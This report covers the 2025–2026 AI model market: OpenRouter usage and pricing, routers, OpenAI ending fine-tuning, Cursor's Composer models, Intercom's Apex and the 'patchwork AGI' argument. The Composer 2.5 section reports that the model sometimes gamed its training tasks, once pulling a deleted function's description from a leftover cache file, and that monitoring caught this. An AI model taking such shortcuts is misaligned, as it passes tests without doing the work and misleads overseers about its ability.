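In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai, which makes software for tracking the use of models, objected to the finding about small models. People often run these models on their own laptops and servers, and OpenRouter has no record of that use. Aubakirova and colleagues make the same point and accept that the total use of small models may have grown. Mozilla.ai offers no count, so neither source settles whether small models are becoming more or less popular overall. The OpenRouter data support the narrower conclusion that customers who rent open-weight models by the token have less reason to choose very small ones, because the provider supplies the memory.

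OpenRouter's customers also differ from businesses in general. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, younger and more startup-oriented. People who want several models have more reason to open an account there than people who want one, so the variety of models OpenRouter's customers use is weak evidence of how many an ordinary company needs. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that a sample of 380 trillion OpenRouter tokens represented about 2% of global AI use.

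The study concludes that the use of many models is "a fundamental property of the market", which is also OpenRouter's sales pitch, and its five authors had a financial interest in that conclusion. Three worked at OpenRouter and two at a16z, a venture capital firm. In February 2025 a16z led a $12.5 million investment in OpenRouter, according to Help Net Security's *OpenRouter raises $40 million to simplify AI model overload*, and it was still an investor in May 2026. The study's counts are probably sound, because Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's published figures separately and saw a similar mix of uses and suppliers. Their team also had connections to the industry, including authors at Microsoft and Amazon.

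### How much price affects use

Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5 to 0.7% more, and concluded that demand depends little on price. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price, with everything else held constant. The study's figures would put it at about −0.06. If that were right, Anthropic could double its prices and lose only about 4% of its traffic.

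But the study compared different models, whose quality varies along with their prices. Suppose a good model at $2 and a weak one at $1 have equal traffic. Price would appear to make no difference, even if each model would lose half its customers if its price doubled.

Demirer and colleagues got closer to a true elasticity by using the fact that several companies often run the same open-weight model at different prices. In simplified form, they estimated:

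log Q = β log P + other factors

Here Q is the number of tokens of a given model that a provider sells in a day, P is the price it charges, and the other factors include speed and delay. Small changes in a logarithm are roughly percentage changes, so β is the elasticity. The estimate of β depends on which comparison is used.

| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Different models and providers on the same day | −0.55 |
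| Providers of the same model | −1.08 |
| Changes in a provider's price relative to others running the same model that day | −1.11 |

At an elasticity of −1.11, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12% and spending by about 1%. Even this figure overstates how much total AI use depends on price, because a customer who moves DeepSeek traffic from one provider to another isn't using more AI. OpenRouter's software may also have made some of these switches itself, since it considers price when a customer hasn't named a provider. Demirer and colleagues expect total demand to respond much less to price in the short run. It could respond more over several years, because companies need time to find new uses for cheap tokens.

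Customers seem reluctant to switch between open and closed models. In a student study at New York University, Lisk (2026) found much more switching within each group than between the two, though switching within groups was also limited. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of another in the same group rose by about 1.3% on average.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic almost token for token and hardly affected other companies' models. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use, which suggests that customers gave it work they had not previously paid a model to do. Cheap models can therefore gain a large share of traffic without taking much business from expensive ones.

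### Rising bills and a market for routers

By mid-2026 many companies were worried about their AI spending. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) reported in July that business AI bills had tripled despite collapsing token prices, because agents use many more tokens per task. Some companies capped each employee's AI spending. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said token prices might need to fall by as much as 90% for AI use to spread.

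潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* describes how these bills led to a market for routers. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, said its gateway for managing models was popular because many companies were spending their budgets too fast. Uber had used up a year's AI budget in one quarter, according to a June headline on the same news site.

Companies that sell routers report large savings, but their figures measure different things. Palantir, a data analysis company, says its Evolve tool cut the computing cost of one task by 97% by moving it from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. That saving requires all the work to move to the smaller model. If a fifth of the requests still needed the larger one, the bill would fall by 78%.

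Another Evolve customer, the builder McCarthy, used 60% fewer tokens in a quarter than a year before. Sending a request to a cheaper model doesn't by itself shorten it, so much of that reduction probably came from Evolve's other functions, which rewrite prompts and block duplicate requests. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, gave a clearer measure of quality, reporting that its router matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on a programming benchmark at 35% lower cost.

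These are the sellers' own results. Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the router company Martian, warned that elaborate routers sometimes do better on benchmarks than in real use. He also said it was hard to predict the best model from a user's first prompt, which agrees with the independent tests of routers.

### The price cuts of 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, though unevenly. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship prices showed almost no steady trend. Models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't, which helped keep flagship prices up.

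Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as the original GPT-4 had fallen to about a thousandth of its earlier level in two years. Yet the average price customers paid during 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers mostly responded to falling prices by moving to more capable models.

That changed in 2026, when the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Paid use rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold. The 83% drop reflects both price cuts by developers and customers switching to cheaper models.

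Leading laboratories cut prices too. Mills (2026) wrote in August, in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, that average token costs had dropped sharply since mid-May as these companies tried to win back customers. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small general model, by 80% and the mid-sized Terra's by 20%. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI credited the cuts to its larger GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had rewritten some of OpenAI's server software to use the chips more efficiently.

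The cut made specialists much harder to justify. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) puts Luna's price after the cut at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which implies $1 and $6 before. For a support department whose tokens are half input and half output, the average price fell from $3.50 to $0.70 per million tokens. The specialist in the first break-even example costs $200,000 to build and $0.50 per million tokens to run, so its break-even volume rises from 67 billion tokens to a trillion. At ten billion tokens a year, the department would need a hundred years to recover its money, instead of just under seven.

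OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes an unusually clear test of how customers respond to price. Luna and Terra were discounted by 50% from 27 July to 14 August. Combined with OpenAI's permanent cuts, this made Luna 90% cheaper and Terra 60% cheaper for most of that time. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, which had no discount, rose by 11%.

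At those prices, spending on Luna rose by about 38% and spending on Terra more than doubled. After allowing for Sol's growth, the elasticities are roughly −1.1 for Luna and −1.8 for Terra, far from the estimate of −0.06 from comparing models. But all three models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use might have changed anyway.

About three quarters of the share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models. Price cuts therefore seem to draw customers from competitors more readily than new releases do. Of the more than 100,000 customers who tried the two models during the discount, 32% were still using them in the six days after it ended. Luna's permanent price was still 80% lower than at launch, which gave customers a reason to stay.

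### The ranking in late 2026

OpenRouter publishes a ranking of models by tokens used. According to Mills, the top five in August were all open-weight or open-source, while OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten and Anthropic had none. By late November, Chinese models held seven of the top ten places. The table shows the top eight for the week of 23 to 29 November, from *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (刘, 2026).

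| Rank | Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 100 |
| 2 | Hy4 flash | Tencent | 26.6 |
| 3 | V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | not given |
| 4 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.AI | not given |
| 5 | GPT-6.1 Luna | OpenAI | 7.39 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 6.55 |
| 7 | M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | not given |
| 8 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | not given |

Customers used 252 trillion tokens that week, compared with 6.18 trillion in the first week of December 2025, when the leading models all came from xAI, Anthropic and Google. In the week to 6 December 2026, the total fell to 235 trillion. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* that use of DeepSeek's leading model fell to 85.9 trillion tokens, while use of Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 40% to 9.21 trillion.

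American and Chinese companies are much closer when measured by requests instead of tokens. In that December week, four American companies received 46.9% of text requests and four Chinese companies received 43.9%. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion requests that week, averaging about 29,000 tokens each. A year earlier it handled about 1.1 billion, averaging around 5,600 tokens each. Most of the growth in tokens came from customers making about seven times as many requests, each about five times as long. Agents that reread their instructions at every step would produce this pattern.

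### Where the money goes

Spending seems to favour the expensive models. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports that non-Chinese models were still far ahead by money spent on OpenRouter in late November. DeepSeek's leading model handled about 15 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5 in the last week of that month, so Opus would bring in more money if its average price per token were more than about 15 times DeepSeek's. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models took in more than Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time in 2026.

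Most AI spending doesn't pass through OpenRouter. SiliconANGLE puts OpenRouter's revenue in March 2026 at about $50 million a year, and a fee of 5% would imply customer spending of around $1 billion. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* (2026), estimated that organisations and people outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June. On these figures, OpenRouter would handle roughly 1% of that spending. A large company with its own contract at OpenAI or Anthropic could be spending far more on frontier models than the ranking suggests.

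Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers include more established businesses. The share of customers using only one model in a month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly over half in mid-2025. But most businesses that used several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. The researchers took this as a sign that companies were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work by task. Companies may divide their work more now, because the records end before the router market grew quickly, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI.

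### Cheap generalists, few specialists

The models that gained most on OpenRouter in 2026 were general-purpose. Developers use names such as Flash for the lighter, cheaper models in a family, and DeepSeek, Tencent, Z.AI and MiniMax each had one near the top of the ranking. The ranking shows that customers chose cheaper models, but these aren't necessarily small enough to run on a laptop, since a large mixture-of-experts model can also be cheap.

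Routers make similar choices. 潘 reports that OpenRouter's automatic router picked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 about 10%. Palantir's 97% saving also came from a small general model. The Japanese laboratory Sakana AI built a system that divides work by subject, sending mathematics mainly to GPT-5.5 and science to Gemini, though both models can do both subjects.

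Coding is the main exception. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B created most of the demand for medium-sized open-weight models when it appeared in November 2024. A year later, Grok Code Fast 1 was among the most used models, helped by a period when xAI offered it for free. The programming market is large enough for a model built for it to find plenty of customers. By late November 2026, though, none of the eight models in the table was a coding specialist.

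Other professions didn't produce specialists of comparable size. Demirer and colleagues ranked models separately for 12 kinds of use, including law, health and finance, and in late 2025 Google's general models led just over half of them. Customers wanted more capable models for some tasks than for others. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings, compared with $0.17 for translation, and chose much less capable models for translation than for programming. They were choosing general models whose price and ability suited the task, which doesn't require training a model specially for it.

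About a third of the tokens in the week to 6 December went to models outside the top ten, and some of those models could be specialists. More specialists are probably missing from the data, because a company that fine-tunes a model for its own work has no need to sell it on OpenRouter. At 2,000 calls a minute, Airbnb's content checker alone would handle 20 million requests a week, equal to about 0.25% of OpenRouter's total. OpenRouter's data are therefore good evidence that customers who rent ready-made models prefer generalists, but they are a poor guide to what companies build for themselves.

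### Other reasons to use several suppliers

Some companies want a choice of models because they don't want to hand their data to a frontier laboratory. Akshay Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, told Mills that customers might keep using commercial models but wanted the option of models specific to them. A router can send confidential documents only to providers the company trusts, and the company might still use a frontier model for public material.

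A model can also become unavailable at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A support department that receives ten million messages a year would receive about 520,000 in those 19 days. If it relied on one of those models, it would need a replacement it had already tested, even if the replacement cost more.

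Open-weight models carry less of this risk because a developer can't take back copies that others have downloaded. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten providers, while most closed models had only one. But many of the leading open-weight models come from China, and a new American restriction could still stop some companies from using them.

A business could send 95% of its requests to one model and the rest to a backup supplier's model, to check that the backup still works with its prompts and tools. Even so, the business would count as a user of several models.

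The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter. OpenRouter (2026) announced the sale without a price, but Mills reports more than $8 billion, and SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, reports more than $7 billion. Sacra, a research firm, notes an earlier Wall Street Journal report of talks at about $10 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May, so Stripe agreed to pay several times that for a company whose revenue depends on customers continuing to buy from many suppliers. OpenRouter promised that Stripe would not influence which models it sends requests to.

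## OpenAI closes fine-tuning while Cursor and Intercom train their own models

OpenRouter's data leave out most of the specialised models that companies train for themselves. Companies used to be able to get one without renting chips, by paying OpenAI to fine-tune a GPT model, but in May 2026 OpenAI told developers it was ending this service. That spring Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Intercom, which makes customer service software, released specialised models they had built from open-weight models.

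### What OpenAI is closing

To fine-tune a model, a developer uploaded example requests with good replies, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those replies. OpenAI then gave the developer a private model name to use in place of the standard one. It also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model attempted tasks and learned from a grading program's scores.

Developers paid for their tuned models by the token, so they avoided the cost of idle chips that comes with running a private specialist.

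OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three steps for closing fine-tuning. From 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

The models OpenAI offered for fine-tuning were already ageing. A developer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that only GPT-4.1 models could be trained on examples and only o4-mini could be trained with reinforcement learning. Both came out in April 2025. OpenAI then scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for retirement on 23 October 2026, along with the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

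OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. Developers on the forum guessed that it wanted to save money or was short of chips, and one wondered whether newer models would follow instructions well enough to make tuning unnecessary. OpenAI may also have been trimming its product range. In June it announced the end of three other developer tools, for testing models, building agents and storing prompts. The closure is weak evidence that fine-tuning doesn't pay, since OpenAI could have found the service unprofitable even if many customers found it worth buying.

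### Why a tuned model disappears with its base

OpenAI will run existing fine-tuned models only until it retires the base models they were built on. Like Apple's adapters, the changes made by fine-tuning work with only one version of a model. Customers never receive the base model's parameters, so they can't run it elsewhere after OpenAI switches it off. OpenAI has little reason to keep an old model in memory for a few customers, since their requests would fill only small batches.

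Customers still have their training examples and can use them to fine-tune another company's model. OpenAI instead recommends newer standard models, such as GPT-5.4 mini for those who had tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A tuned model has to recover its tuning cost before the provider retires it. Suppose the support department spends $45,000 on tuning a model and saves $4.50 per million tokens. At ten billion tokens a year, it needs a year to recover the money. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so the department could lose its tuned model with only half the money recovered.

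A company that starts from an open-weight model keeps a copy of the parameters and decides when to stop using them, but it has to arrange the training and the chips itself.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor's customers use AI agents to write and repair software. Many of these agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell their own coding agents. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model for this work alone. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose its base model by testing coding knowledge, the ability to predict Cursor's own code, and speed. Cursor picked Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. After others had reported this, Moonshot confirmed it and said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial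 partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of text, mostly code, by having it predict the next token. To test whether this would help later on, the team trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model the same way for different lengths of time, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better earned higher rewards. Three versions is a small sample, but the result gave Cursor some reason to pay for the longer training.

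The reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

1. Software copies a code project onto a virtual machine and gives the model a task, such as a bug report.
2. The model makes several separate attempts. In each one it can read and edit files, run commands and search the code, with the same tools that it would have in Cursor's product.
3. Software scores each attempt, mainly on whether the code is correct, but also on whether it is concise and follows good engineering practice.
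4. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. The model moves on to a new task and never trains on the same one twice.

In the fourth step, each attempt has a weight equal to its own reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − r̄

If two of four attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.5 and the weights are +0.5 and −0.5. A common version of this method also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Cursor left that step out because it exaggerates small differences. If all four attempts work but one has slightly untidy code, the scores might be 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The untidy attempt then has a weight of −0.015, which has little effect on training. Dividing by the standard deviation would change that weight to −1.73, a larger penalty than the −1 a failed attempt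 in the first group would get from the same calculation.

Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests, so it subtracted a penalty for effort from the reward:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen for illustration, an increase in x from 3 to 8 raises the penalty from 2 to 4, while an increase from 99 to 104, late in a long job, raises it only from 18 to about 18.5. The model therefore learns to finish small jobs quickly without abandoning large ones.

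When a job produces more text than Composer 2 can take in at once, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training discourages summaries that leave out important details.

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same base model. On a job with hundreds of tool calls, a single score at the end does little to show which call was a mistake. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct individual calls. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, software goes back to that point and inserts a reminder listing the available tools, which makes the model more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards its probabilities with it. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a hint.

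Cursor also used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working project, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the project's tests. Composer sometimes found shortcuts, and once recovered the description of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Cursor detected these shortcuts with monitoring software. A company without it might reward them and end up with a model that is good at passing tests but worse at writing code.

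Cursor's *Composer* puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the computing power used to build Composer 2.5, which leaves 15% for Moonshot's training of the base model. On that count, Cursor used nearly six times as much as Moonshot. Cursor doesn't explain what it counted, and running the practice attempts could account for much of Cursor's share. Either way, this was a far larger project than the few chip-hours of fine-tuning that Belcak and colleagues had in mind for small models.

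### Scores and prices

Cursor tested Composer 2 on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its engineers' work. The table gives the scores as percentages, nearly all from Cursor's own agent software.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
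| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench but only about 9 on the public SWE-bench Multilingual test. Moonshot, using its own software, had reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on the public test, which would reduce the gain to less than a point. CursorBench is more like the work Cursor's customers do. Its requests are short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. But Cursor designed both the test and the training around this kind of work, so CursorBench is a better measure of Composer's value inside Cursor than of its general coding ability.

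Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that tests AI models, scored Composer 2.5 at 62 on its index of coding agents, up from 48 for Composer 2. Only Claude Opus 4.7, at 66, and GPT-5.5, at 65, scored higher, both with high reasoning settings. They cost $4.10 and $4.82 per task, while Composer 2.5 cost 7 cents, or 44 cents in its fast version. With medium settings, rival models cost $1.24 to $2.21.

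Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for the standard version. The fast version is the default and costs six times as much. In July, OpenAI was charging $5 for input and $30 for output for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful model in the GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

The further training made Composer better but not cheaper to run, because it has the same design as Kimi K2.5. Cursor saves money because a model of this size can now do work that would otherwise have gone to a more expensive one.

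Composer is not small either. It has about a hundred times as many parameters as the rough limit for a small model, too many to fit on any phone or laptop. Cursor thinks rival models of similar ability are probably larger still, but it has undercut them on price without using a small model.

### Composer since May

About three weeks after Composer 2.5 appeared, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general model. Cursor measured its score at 69.8% at medium effort, costing $8.27 per task, and 72.9% at maximum effort, costing $18.02 per task. Composer 2.5 had scored 63.2% on the same version of CursorBench, but Fable 5's cost meant Composer remained attractive for routine work.

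Cheap general models are a more direct threat. OpenAI's July price cut brought GPT-5.6 Luna to less than half of Composer's standard price. Luna might need more tokens or fail more often on the same jobs, so a fair comparison would use the cost per finished task.

Cursor itself moved towards general models. In July it released Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls Composer 2.5 a coding specialist and says the new model was deliberately trained more broadly, on research papers and other knowledge work as well as code. The training data also included trillions of tokens from Cursor's own product. A company's private data can therefore improve general models, not only specialised ones.

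SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August for $60 billion in shares, tbreak (2026) reports. Cursor expected SpaceX's chips to let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Access to those chips and SpaceX's existing plans for Grok may explain the move to general models better than any weakness in Composer. By autumn the partners had introduced Grok 4.7. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model scored 46.3% on a harder version of CursorBench, behind the general model Fable 5.1 at 51.8%, but led Fable by 19.6% to 6.7% on a test of legal work.

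The purchase also showed how much Cursor depended on its suppliers. OpenAI announced in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that access has continued past that date, with no new deadline. A company with a capable model of its own can survive such a dispute more easily, even if that model is slightly worse than the supplier's.

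At the end of November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. In early December it still offered Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi K2.5 base, as its most price-efficient coding model. Cursor has promised more models of that size.

### Intercom's Apex

Intercom's Fin agent answers customers' questions for other businesses and handles more than two million conversations a week. In March 2026 Intercom gave it a new model, Fin Apex 1.0. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) reports that Intercom started from an open-weight model, which it hasn't named, and trained it further on its own data. VentureBeat calls Apex small, but outsiders can't check its size without knowing the base model.

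Intercom measured how often each model fully resolved a customer's problem without a human, and shared the results with VentureBeat.

| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

If Apex handled all two million weekly conversations, the difference of two percentage points would mean about 40,000 more resolved than with GPT-5.4. At the $5 that a human reply cost in the earlier examples, that would save Intercom's customers $200,000 a week, before any saving on tokens. A business with a thousand conversations a week would save only $100, too little to pay for its own model. Intercom can afford one because it spreads the cost over all the businesses that use Fin.

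Intercom also reports that a large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight when Apex replaced Fin's previous model. Intercom chose this one example, and it does not compare Apex with the best model available.

According to the Fin website, Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. A version for jobs with several steps achieves 15% more than Claude Sonnet 5. These are relative increases, so they can't be added to the rates in the table. Intercom sells Fin and made all of these measurements itself. Anyone testing Fin independently would have to decide how to count customers who give up and leave, since they too end the conversation without asking for a human.

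### How far open-weight models trail

Cursor and Intercom both built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the quality of those models limits what they can achieve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found its score on an index of many benchmarks, then the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

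| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka's method measures only the gap between products that customers can use, and laboratories may have had unreleased models at the same level earlier.

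Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model for public questions or accidentally train it on the answers. A company choosing a base model would learn more by testing models privately on its own work, as Cursor did.

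The gap also depends on the task. In August, Ruby on Rails (2026), which makes a popular tool for building websites, published coding results for 12 models. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 90%, level with Claude Fable 5 and just behind Claude Opus 5 at 92%. Grok 4.6, which Cursor helped train, scored 83%. A business might therefore do well enough at ordinary web programming with a free general model, without training it further.

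### How long a lead lasts

A simple model shows what a specialist's lead depends on. Let L be the number of months by which the open-weight base trails the best closed models when it comes out, and D the months that a company needs to specialise it. Let G be the gain from that training in the company's own field, measured in months of progress by general models. Then:

lead at launch = G − L − D

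Suppose the training takes two months and is worth seven months of general progress. With Epoch AI's average lag of four months, the specialist starts one month ahead. If the base model is only two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, the specialist starts three months ahead. If the true lag is nine months, in line with the private benchmarks, the specialist starts four months behind and never leads.

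Cursor's results suggest that its training roughly made up for starting from a base model that was behind the best general models. Composer 2 scored between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on CursorBench in March, and Composer 2.5 was within two points of the best general models in May. Between those two releases, Cursor improved by 11 points on one version of the test without changing the base model, so a company can also keep up for a while by training more. About three weeks after Composer 2.5, Fable 5 moved well ahead.

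A short lead makes the cost of training hard to recover. Suppose a company like Cursor spent $40 million on training (an invented figure) and saved 80 cents per task, the difference between Composer's fast version and the cheapest medium-effort rival. It would break even after 50 million tasks. If a general model matched the price and quality of the company's model after three months, the company would need to complete about 560,000 tasks a day to break even by then.

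The company could regain its lead by switching to a new open-weight base model, but it would have to repeat the training. It could still use its practice tasks, scoring software and customer data, which may have been expensive to build.

Intercom's lead may last longer than Cursor's. GPT-5.4 scored 15 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on CursorBench, but the two models resolved exactly the same share of customers' problems in Intercom's test. Better general models seem to help much less with support than with coding, perhaps because many failures in support come from missing information or from company rules that require a human. A new general model would then be less likely to overtake Apex, but Intercom would also gain less by moving Apex to a stronger base model.

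## What each outcome means for the first AGI

Cursor and Intercom each turned a general model into a specialist for one kind of work. If thousands of companies did the same, their specialists might together cover most of the work people do, though none could alone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do, and most safety research assumes that one laboratory will build it as a single system. Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a network of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI.

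### From cheap specialists to a general network

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is far too expensive for most tasks, because the customer gains too little from its extra ability. Businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough, they argue, which supports a growing number of specialised agents. Developers then have more to gain from routers that send each task to the right agent than from a single model that does everything.

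Shared protocols help agents from different companies work together. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, connects AI systems to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents pass work to one another. A network with enough agents and good enough routing could do any task people can. The paper calls this kind of AGI a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

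The main example from Tomašev and colleagues is a financial report that four agents write together. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

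However, the four agents differ mainly in their tools. One general model with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could do all four jobs in turn. The paper allows for this, saying that agents may be copies of one base model and that the software around a model can specialise it. That makes a patchwork easier to build but weakens the price argument, because copies of a frontier model cost as much per token as the original.

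If frontier models become much cheaper, Tomašev and colleagues expect that custom specialists may still cost slightly less. But a slight saving rarely pays for building a new specialist. If a specialist costs $45,000 to build and saves 10 cents per million tokens, it would need to process 450 billion tokens to break even. Companies might keep the specialists they already had, but they would have less reason to build more.

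The speed of any transition would depend on how easily companies can connect agents. With electricity and information technology, companies spent years reorganising before productivity rose much. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents stays difficult, but if shared standards make it almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. A better orchestrator could also make existing agents suddenly more capable as a group. People might fill some gaps by doing narrow jobs for the agents. According to the paper, this would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the goals.

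A later paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), builds on this argument without testing it. It calls the economic case compelling and proposes a blockchain system of contracts and courts to govern the agents. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has designed a digital token for use in that system.

### Drexler's AI services

Tomašev and colleagues trace the idea to the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. A complete set of services would amount to general intelligence if it included the service of developing new ones. Drexler thought the practical incentives to build a single AGI agent "appear surprisingly weak", because customers could get the same results from the services.

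Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers some of the points. Software could describe each task and each service by a list of numbers, then choose the service whose list points in the most similar direction. A common measure of this is cosine similarity:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t is the task's list of numbers and s is the service's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each list's overall size. Suppose the three numbers in a list stand for language, medicine and images, and the task of translating a medical leaflet is (3, 2, 0). A general translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.83, a medical text service at (1, 1, 0) scores 0.98 and an X-ray reader at (0, 1, 1) scores 0.39, so the software picks the medical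 text service. Real systems use many more numbers and learn them from data. Drexler notes that Alibaba was already matching customers to products this way, with billions of items.

A high score shows that a service handles similar tasks, but not that it will do this one well. Tests of routers found the same weakness.

Some tasks would not be covered by any existing specialist. For these, Drexler proposes a slower and more expensive service that trains a new specialist on demand. AI research systems would support this service and could invent new designs when training alone was not enough.

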